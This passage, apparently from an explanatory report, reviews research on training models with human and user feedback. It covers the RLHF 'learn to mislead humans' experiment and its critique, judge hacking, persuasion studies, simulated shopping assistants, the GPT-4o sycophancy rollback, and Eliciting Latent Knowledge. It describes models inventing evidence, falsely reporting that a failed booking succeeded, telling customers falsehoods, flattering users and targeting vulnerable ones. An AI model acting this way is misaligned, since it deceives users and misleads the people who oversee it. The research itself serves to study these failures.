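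A single threshold would also suit some uses badly. A 70% chance of being right is good enough for naming an actor but far too low for giving the dose of a medicine. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would depend on the likely harm, and propose stating the threshold openly because people could not agree on one for every use. They also recognise that a model can do more than answer or decline. It could give the season of a birthday instead of inventing the day, ask a question, or offer its best guess with a warning. Users may well accept these responses more readily than a refusal, but a benchmark that has scores only for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions cannot reward them well.

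## Does training on human ratings make models more convincing but no more correct?

Training on human ratings can make a model more convincing without making it more correct, at least when the score used in training doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the main experiment with human evaluators, RLHF made wrong answers much more convincing and barely improved accuracy. Critics later found that in one of its two tasks, the model rarely received the text it needed to answer correctly, and the reward model received none of it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. But experiments from 2026 found the same pattern with AI judges that received the whole question.

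### How the experiment worked

In an experiment presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model on an automatic score that stands in for human ratings also teaches it to fool people.

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a story or article by choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words). Several careful readers with no time limit had already determined which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test, and each problem had 34 tests on average.

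The models were Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, both small, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Wen and colleagues first trained them to imitate good answers, then used RLHF.

They tried two reward models for the reading task. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgements of arguments about reading questions, and the general one on 38,716 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena.

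For programming, the researchers didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Passing these tests had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between different evaluators' verdicts (0.63). Actual correctness had a lower correlation with evaluators' verdicts, at 0.49.

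The evaluators were 35 experienced readers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. Wen and colleagues had dropped 20 others who were careless, cheated or did badly in practice rounds. Readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage, though reading all of it would take most people about 15 minutes. Programmers had 10 minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and no evaluator knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

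### More approval with the same accuracy

Approval rose in all three versions of the experiment, while accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so that the errors compared come from the same questions.

| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were mistaken | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
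| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

These figures show little sign that RLHF also led people to accept more right answers. Approving an extra wrong answer raises both approval and mistakes, while approving an extra right answer raises approval but reduces mistakes. In programming, approval and mistakes both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the extra approval must have gone to wrong programs.

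The same calculation, which assumes that accuracy did not change, gives a similar result for the reading task. After training with the general reward model, evaluators approved about eight more wrong answers and one more right answer in every 100. After training with the task-specific reward model, they approved about 11 more wrong answers and five fewer right ones. More than half of their verdicts were then wrong, which is worse than chance.

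The error rate rose for most evaluators, so a few gullible ones can't explain the result. It rose for 71% of readers with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one, and nine of the 10 programmers. People also kept trying. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

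### What made the wrong answers convincing

In the reading task, the model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but what it made up afterwards was more plausible. One question was about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals. Before RLHF, the model defended the wrong answer with a vague argument. Afterwards, it supported the same answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The later arguments also contradicted themselves less often. Some used real quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer, which would mislead even a reader who looked them up.

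Wrong programs became harder to read after RLHF, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. They also had fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first. In one case, the original model put a key step in its own function, where evaluators easily found the mistake. The program written after RLHF used many nested loops and passed every test the evaluators wrote, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original program.

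The training score rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, and evaluators also mostly wrote simple tests, so programs that scored well in training would tend to pass the evaluators' tests too. These results could therefore arise without any intention to deceive.

Wen and colleagues also ran RLHF with true correctness as the reward, and had people judge answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Accuracy rose, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong answers than they had after the original training. Approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, this was because the reward depended only on the choice of answer, so the model's explanations remained unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. A developer who looked only at approval would have preferred the models from the original training, which had not become more accurate.

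### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the reading results came largely from serious bugs. They had planned to build on the experiment, but when they reran it, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time after RLHF. Even the published pre-RLHF model chose B 88.5% of the time.

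They traced this to the code, which cut each story off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. When they used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, it classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to settle the question. So in most cases the model could only guess and make its guess sound good.

The reward model couldn't correct this, because it was given the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but no part of the story. It had no way to check whether a quotation was real, so it could reward an argument for sounding right.

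Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward model. With the original code, the training score rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. Next, they gave both models the full stories and replaced Llama 2, which couldn't read texts that long, with Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

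The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs, but they did not rerun the training for this task.

### The authors' reply

Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the critique posted in December 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum. They said that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts even if the leading laboratories can.

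They also said they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who judge answers under time pressure and can't check a long article. They had not told the model to deceive anyone, trained it on examples of deception, or explicitly rewarded deception. They considered a flawed reward part of what the experiment was designed to study.

The second argument is partly convincing. Evaluators did have only three minutes for a text that takes about 15 minutes to read. But they could search it for a quotation or read the most relevant paragraph, which the reward model couldn't do. Real reward models can have a similar limitation, since they usually can't open the pages an answer cites.

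The argument about shortened texts is weaker. A company with limited computing power could use shorter stories, so it would have little reason to train a model on questions after removing the text needed to answer most of them.

The original paper also described its training as standard practice and didn't discuss these choices. An appendix lists the inputs to the reward model and the language model but doesn't mention the story for either, even though the language model was given its beginning. A reader therefore couldn't have told from the list what the reward model was missing.

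### What survives

The critique is also incomplete because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions of the experiment and recruited no human evaluators. They showed that a model can learn to answer correctly when it has the text, but they did not test whether people would still find its remaining errors more convincing.

Their follow-up test also complicates their explanation. They shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, but kept Llama 3.1 and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but it no longer fell as the training score rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, although they say elsewhere in the critique that it does. The change of model or the new instructions must also have mattered.

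One possible reason is that the new instructions described a system for marking which quotations appeared in the story. If that system was running, invented quotations would no longer have raised the reward, even when the reward model wasn't given the story. Marking quotations would be sensible in a real system, but it does more than restore the missing text.

The critics also counted a run as reward hacking only if accuracy fell. Wen and colleagues' claim also covers models that become more convincing while their accuracy stays flat. The follow-up test had no human evaluators, so nobody knows whether that happened there.

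The control run gives some further support to Wen and colleagues' conclusion. Rewarding correct answers improved accuracy in both tasks, presumably with the same shortened texts, so the models could still learn to answer correctly more often. But the improvement in reading may have come from patterns in the answer options rather than from understanding the stories.

The strongest remaining finding is that a model trained on a score that did not depend on correctness also learned to persuade people. Those people could see the passage or run the code, and were paid to catch errors. The critics did not test this finding, and they accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. They point out that this has already happened in real products trained on feedback from users rather than hired annotators.

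The shortening weakens the programming result less than the reading result, since about two thirds of the problem descriptions were complete. In the LessWrong version, the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if the shortening explained most of the programming result. But that experiment used 10 evaluators and a score made from two simple tests, which is much cruder than the test suites a developer could use. It also didn't strictly train on human ratings.

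We can infer little about ordinary RLHF from the sizes of the effects. A developer who gives both the model and the reward model enough information should see smaller effects, and may well get a more accurate model.

### When the judge can see everything

Apparently nobody has since repeated the human part of the experiment under better conditions. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised both satisfaction ratings and the amount of misleading language, but the most closely controlled later experiments use AI judges. Those experiments test whether the effect depends on missing information, but they can't show how people would react.

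In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small Qwen3 model answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and then trained on those judgements. The judge saw the whole problem, which contained everything needed to solve it. Training raised the judge's acceptance rate from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

The wrong answers also became more convincing to judge models not used in the training. A Llama model accepted 57% of them, up from 48%, and a Gemma model accepted 92%, up from 76%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge did not become more lenient.

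Accuracy was so low because the model had to answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. When Zhou let models reason step by step, the models got 76% to 88% of problems right, and the gap between the share accepted and the share correct was only about 9 to 13 points. This gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a judge can wrongly accept at most 10% of answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, but up to 80% from one that is right 20% of the time. Current models are very accurate on school maths, so any similar effect would have to appear on harder questions.

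Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested 12 pairings of small models with AI judges on similar problems. Accuracy on new problems did not detectably improve in any pairing, but the judges' acceptance rate rose in all 11 pairings where it was recorded. The table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained against three Qwen2.5 judges and against the answer key.

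| Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Judge with 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Judge with 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Answer key | Not applicable | 61% → 65% |

Larger judges of the same family were harder to fool, but the largest still accepted more answers even though accuracy had not improved. In one answer it accepted, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. A hurried human might also miss an error that appears only in the last step.

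A model might fail to improve because the training was too short or the problems were too hard. In the last row, however, rewarding correct answers did raise this model's accuracy. A smaller model with 0.5 billion parameters showed no detectable gain even when trained with the answer key, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judge.

Zhou found that making a judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the candidate helps when the judge can solve the problem itself. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. Telling it to recompute the answer while looking at the candidate did little, and it still accepted 72%. The evaluators in the reading task had no time to work out their own answers first.

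### Persuasion in real conversations

The largest study of human reactions, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), measured persuasion instead of approval. In total, 76,977 British adults took part in experiments in which 19 models tried to change people's minds on 707 political issues. The researchers compared people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

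Researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and used the one with the highest predicted effect. With Llama models, this raised the average change in opinion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The loss of accuracy is small, but the method only chose among replies the model could already write. RLHF changes what the model writes, so it could have a larger effect.

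A comparison of two versions of GPT-4o found a much larger difference. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. The two were probably about the same size and differed mainly in their later training. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it did that training, so this comparison can't show that human ratings caused either change.

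The number of claims a model made seems to have mattered much more for persuasion than whether they were false. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, models changed more minds when they gave more facts and evidence, and inaccurate claims had no clear extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. When told to concentrate on facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%, perhaps because it ran short of true claims that supported its case.

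Political persuasion differs from approval of a factual answer, because many of the issues had no correct answer and someone can be persuaded by a chatbot without liking it. But the experiments show that selecting replies for their effect on people can reduce accuracy even when no one asks for false claims.

Stronger training for persuasion can make models invent far more claims. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), small Qwen3 models played prosecutors in historical trials and had to persuade an AI juror using a fixed list of evidence. The only substantial reward was for changing the juror's mind. With a sceptical juror, the models went from inventing about one claim per trial to more than six.

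Honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not favor them over dishonest ones. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining instructions on acceptable methods, some training on honest examples, and a penalty for dishonest tactics. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained Llama models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 percentage points and the models stayed about as persuasive as before.

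## What happens when a model is trained on its users' satisfaction?

The model gets better at pleasing users, and in simulations it does so partly by telling them falsehoods. A shopping assistant trained on simulated customers' satisfaction earned nearly perfect ratings even though most of its customers bought products that didn't meet their needs. In real products, training on users' reactions has made models more cheerful and flattering, but the companies have published little about whether factual errors also increased.

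### Why a rating is a forecast

People who ask a chatbot which television to buy usually rate the answer before the television arrives. Their rating depends on how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and that expectation comes largely from what the chatbot just said. The chatbot can therefore get a higher rating either by giving better advice or by making them more optimistic.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish foresight, a judgement the user makes before seeing the result, from hindsight, a judgement made afterwards. Foresight can be wrong even when the assistant hides nothing it did. For example, a customer could read the whole conversation and still misjudge the purchase.

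### The simulated shop

Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop, where a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. The shop offered three products of the same kind, each with a price and eight features. The assistant could see the list of features, but the customer had to ask about them. Each customer had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and some also wanted the lowest price.

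To produce preference data, the simulated customer read conversations with the assistants of two shops and chose the one whose service was more satisfactory. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training. They then measured both the customers' satisfaction and the real value of their purchases, which they called utility:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1.
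- Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

In one example, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C had it and cost $1,860 and $1,438, respectively. Option B cost $1,010, but its resolution was not specified. Buying C would score 1, and buying A would score 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. An assistant trained on immediate satisfaction said that B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest, so the customer bought it.

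As training went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. The first row of the table shows the final results for a small Llama 2 model, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1. The other rows show the results of training on hindsight.

| When the simulated customer gave feedback | Average rating | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
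| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A utility of −0.71 means that customers were worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing. Since only unsuitable purchases score below zero, at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement.

The simulated customers were instructed to reserve the top rating for "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information". This instruction was of little use in rewarding accuracy, because the customers couldn't see the list of features and so had no way to check whether an answer was accurate.

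### Waiting for the outcome

To train on hindsight, Liang and colleagues added a step between the customer's decision and the feedback. After the customer talked to the assistant and decided what to buy, a language model simulated the result, for example by revealing that the new television lacked 8K resolution. The customer then gave feedback, so a false claim that led to a bad purchase now lowered the assistant's score.

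The simulation can be imperfect and still work, because the assistant can't influence the simulator's mistakes if the simulator never sees the sales conversation. That may be why even the assistant's own small model worked fairly well as a simulator, although it predicted outcomes less accurately. Even an ideal assistant could not average a utility of 1, because in some cases no product was suitable and the best result was to buy nothing, so 0.18 is not as low as it may look.

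Hindsight also has to reach far enough into the future. Liang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator sees N steps of what follows, the error in comparing two assistants is at most this share of the largest possible difference between them:

maximum error = γ^(N+1)

Here γ, a number below 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9, ten steps leave a possible error of 31%, while fifty leave less than 1%. A buyer can learn whether a television has the right resolution on the day it arrives, but someone who takes advice about a pension might need to wait decades to learn whether it was good, and a simulator would have to predict those decades well enough to be useful.

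Some outcomes never reveal the mistake, as with the driver who got an unnecessary new engine. In the simulated shop, a list of features determined whether a purchase was suitable, but a simulator of medical advice would need information about which treatment works. A developer with such a simulator could use it to check the advice directly.

### What human shoppers thought

Liang and colleagues also tested two assistants on 200 people in the United States. Both were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, one trained on immediate feedback and one on hindsight. Each person asked an assistant about the products in one of ten shopping scenarios, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers said whether they would keep or return the product. The researchers counted returns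 as regret.

| | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two assistants by the usual rating at the end of a conversation would have found no real difference. Among customers who used the assistant trained on hindsight, those who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to make better purchases, but the researchers found no such relation for the other assistant. How much a company can learn about an answer from its rating therefore depends partly on how honest the assistant is.

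A difference of 0.05 points is a very small reward for misleading people, so training on real customers' ratings might push a model towards false claims more weakly than training on simulated customers did. The training used no human feedback, but the researchers checked the simulated customers' judgments against those of 30 people on each of ten scenarios. The simulated customers agreed with the majority every time. That is encouraging, but ten scenarios are few. If the true rate of agreement were 85%, they would still match the majority on all ten about one time in five.

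The shoppers were also spending imaginary money, and there were only ten scenarios. Real buyers might ask more questions or read the product page, although the experiments on checking suggest that many wouldn't.

### Did the model know it was wrong?

*Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up by largely the same team, examines whether this training makes models worse at identifying the facts or makes them stop reporting facts they can identify. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for the truth. The researchers took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 shopping scenarios and varied the information the assistant had about the feature the customer wanted. The table shows how often a Llama 3 model said that the product had the feature.

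| What the assistant knew | Before training on satisfaction | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The feature was not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common in this test. Before training, the assistant had information confirming the feature in 73% of the cases where it said yes. After training, the figure was only 39%, so a yes was of little use to the customer. Unsupported claims increased most when the feature was not specified. This situation closely resembles one where a model lacks the information to answer an ordinary question.

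The researchers also gave the model multiple-choice questions about the same features and used the probabilities it assigned to the options as a measure of its beliefs. These stayed fairly accurate, even though its statements to customers did not. To measure the gap, they defined a Bullshit Index:

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability the model assigns to a statement and whether its answer to the customer presents that statement as true. The index is near 0 when the answers closely follow the probabilities, and near 1 when the two are unrelated. A model whose answers always contradicted its probabilities would also score near 0, because the answers would still depend on them. Training on satisfaction raised the index by about 0.29.

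A multiple-choice probability is only a rough measure of a model's belief, because it may not guide what the model writes to a customer. Still, the result suggests that more knowledge would not have solved the problem for this model, since it already had much of the information it needed and training rewarded it for saying something else.

The researchers also looked for paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements, as when a salesperson praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks. After accounting for three other kinds of misleading language, paltering in an answer was associated with a drop in the customer's utility of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after. This result is less certain than the count of false claims, because another model labelled the answers and people given the same task agreed poorly with each other.

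The four kinds of misleading language also increased much less outside the shop, by about 8% to 10% in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, compared with 27% to 58% in the shop. An assistant in the shop has an unusually strong incentive to mislead, because it has information the customer wants and nothing else in the feedback penalises a false claim. Both studies trained only small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A commercial developer would normally combine satisfaction with other rewards, including some for accuracy.

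### Different answers for different users

In an earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give negative feedback if the assistant admitted it, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The paper also found that a model can learn to mislead only some of its users.

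The researchers then tried using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety training didn't reliably help either.

In another setting, the assistant played a therapist, and only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. The assistant learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no change, probably because they didn't resemble conversations with the vulnerable users.

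This is one way training on user feedback differs from the annotator-based training in the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves as they talk, which lets a model learn to treat them differently. But in the user-feedback experiment, language models played all the users, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected harm. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce this kind of targeting, but not how often training on real users' feedback would do so.

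### Hearts at Meta

Meta's chatbot lets users respond to a message with a heart. In a study published by Meta, Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which messages would get one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three received rewards for helpfulness and safety. One also received a small reward for predicted hearts, and another received a larger one. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

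| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts were rare, so the 28% increase meant about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000. The model's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Answers did not get longer, because the researchers had made sure that length had little effect on the reward model's scores.

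People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say goodbye more often, sometimes when the user had just said hello. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Fewer questions would be a serious problem in medical conversations, where users often leave out information the chatbot needs.

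The lower helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, so the test compared two kinds of approval. The score doesn't mean that the model made more factual errors, and the paper reports no separate measure of factual accuracy. Han and colleagues recommend combining predicted hearts with other checks, including one for factuality, because hearts alone mostly measure a positive tone.

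### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI learned that training a model on users' approval could make it too flattering. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's answers had been insincere and too supportive.

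OpenAI explained in its second account, on 2 May, that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions as a reward signal, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment separating the effects of the changes.

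The model did well in OpenAI's own tests, and people who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users were also more likely to return to the new version daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that this version was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Vocal users complained immediately after the release. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

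The complaints don't prove that most users disliked the update. People who post about a chatbot may be unusually attentive, and the A/B tests suggest that many others were happy with it. Their satisfaction is part of the problem, because someone who enjoys hearing that a bad business idea is promising has little reason to complain until they lose money on it.

OpenAI first changed the model's written instructions to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let interested users try some models early. It also said it would hold back a release over problems in areas such as hallucination, deception or personality, even if A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress, not to block releases directly.

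### Flattery and factual error

The episode is good evidence that training on user approval can encourage flattery, but weak evidence that it increases factual error. OpenAI didn't say in either of its accounts whether the withdrawn model got more facts wrong. Praising a café that serves soggy cereal shows poor judgement, but it isn't a false answer to a factual question.

Flattery can cause factual errors when a user reveals a false belief, as in the question about cooking pasta in the mountains, but it shouldn't cause errors on neutral questions. So the effect on accuracy depends on how often users reveal false beliefs, which OpenAI didn't report.

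A model can also become more flattering and more capable at the same time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored had improved at math, science and coding, and that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that recent versions before the withdrawn one had also been too sycophantic.

A Wall Street Journal article comes closest to comparing approval with accuracy. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers, millions of which ChatGPT collected each day. The model was very popular, but early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of subjects such as science and reasoning. This suggests that users liked something other than better reasoning, but not that accuracy fell. Such tests also may not cover the everyday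 questions on which people seek advice.

### What developers have said since

OpenAI continued to use user feedback. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

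In December, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a reprint of the Journal's article. They report that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this training and could now benefit from the increase in use, which one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping the signal, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong and users see problems that annotators miss. The company's accounts don't give the signal's current weight.

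In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic and elsewhere, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

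The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes preferred the potentially more harmful answer. Sharma and colleagues warn against relying on short-term preferences, though they note that developers now train models on much more than human feedback. They also accept that some people may want to defer to an AI, in which case a favourable rating would not be a mistake.

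Waiting for a later rating would help with some of these conversations more than others. In about 50 cases, people sent personal messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many soon regretted it. In about 50 others, people came to believe elaborate falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories, and seemed to act on them. Most of those people still believed the falsehoods when they described what they had done, even after losing money or damaging relationships. If a developer had asked them to rate the advice then, they might well have given it another thumbs-up.

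Counting how often people return has the same weakness. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but the withdrawn version had also brought more users back each day. Han and colleagues likewise found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A return visit comes later than a thumbs-up, but the user may still not know whether the answer was right.

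## Is a truthful answer the cheapest way to win approval?

Telling the truth is the easiest way to win approval when a model can produce the right answer and its raters can recognise a wrong one. When raters can't, the highest-scoring strategy is to give whatever answer they will believe, which is often but not always true. Most of the debate about which strategy training produces is theoretical, and the few relevant experiments have had conflicting results.

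### The case for truth

Optimists argue that training should produce truthfulness before deception, because deception is harder. A deceptive model has to keep its false claims consistent with one another, which true claims already are. A truthful model also doesn't need to learn which mistakes its raters tend to miss, and its answers hold up if someone checks them later.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a version of this hope in a 2021 post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. Developers would train a model on questions that people can answer reliably, then ask it harder ones. The model already has some internal picture of the world, and if there is a simple way to put that picture into words, it may naturally learn to answer honestly. Christiano's impression was that many optimistic machine-learning researchers expected to find some way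 to make this work.

There is some recent evidence that honesty is more stable than dishonesty in models. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on dilemmas such as whether to accept a manager's praise for a teammate's analysis when telling the truth would cost them a raise. Models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time when they had to answer immediately, and more often when they reasoned first. Rewording the dilemma, or adding random noise to a model's internal activity, reversed dishonest choices much more often than honest ones.

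But developers had already tuned these models to follow instructions, so the stability may result from that earlier training. The dilemmas also tested what a model recommends when honesty has drawbacks, not whether it gets facts right.

The optimists' argument also has gaps. Consistency helps only if someone compares a model's answers, and most users see one answer to one question. A model can also mislead its raters without having a theory of them. The shopping assistant in *Machine Bullshit* learned to say that products had whatever feature the customer wanted, which is simpler than reading the product list and reporting what is in it.

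### The case against

Suppose raters have a belief about each of 100 questions, are right about 90 of them, and approve of an answer only if it matches their belief. A model that always tells the truth gets 90 approvals, while one that says what the raters believe gets all 100, including ten for wrong answers. With enough training, a model that can predict raters' beliefs should learn to repeat them.

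More sceptical raters don't necessarily solve this. When Wei and colleagues trained models to change an AI juror's mind, the models' rate of using false information reached 73% with a neutral juror and nearly 100% with a stubborn one. This behaviour carried over to settings outside the training, where the larger model's fabrications more than doubled.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give the best-known analysis of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people pick the plan whose predicted video looks best. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and either leaves a convincing fake or tampers with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that this will happen,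 but the video doesn't show it.

People would like to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. So they train an extra component, the reporter, which reads the AI's internal workings and answers questions. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- The direct translator finds what the AI has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
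- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree whenever people can tell what happened. When a thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistakes.

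Even with perfect training answers, it isn't clear whether training would produce the translator or the human simulator. The simulator seems more complicated because it has to contain a model of how people reason, while the translator only has to convert the AI's representation of the world into human terms. But the conversion gets more complicated the more the AI's representation differs from ours. If the AI tracks individual atoms, using that information to answer a question about a diamond could take a longer program than imitating a person. This becomes more likely as the AI's model of the world grows, since the person being imitated doesn't become more complex.

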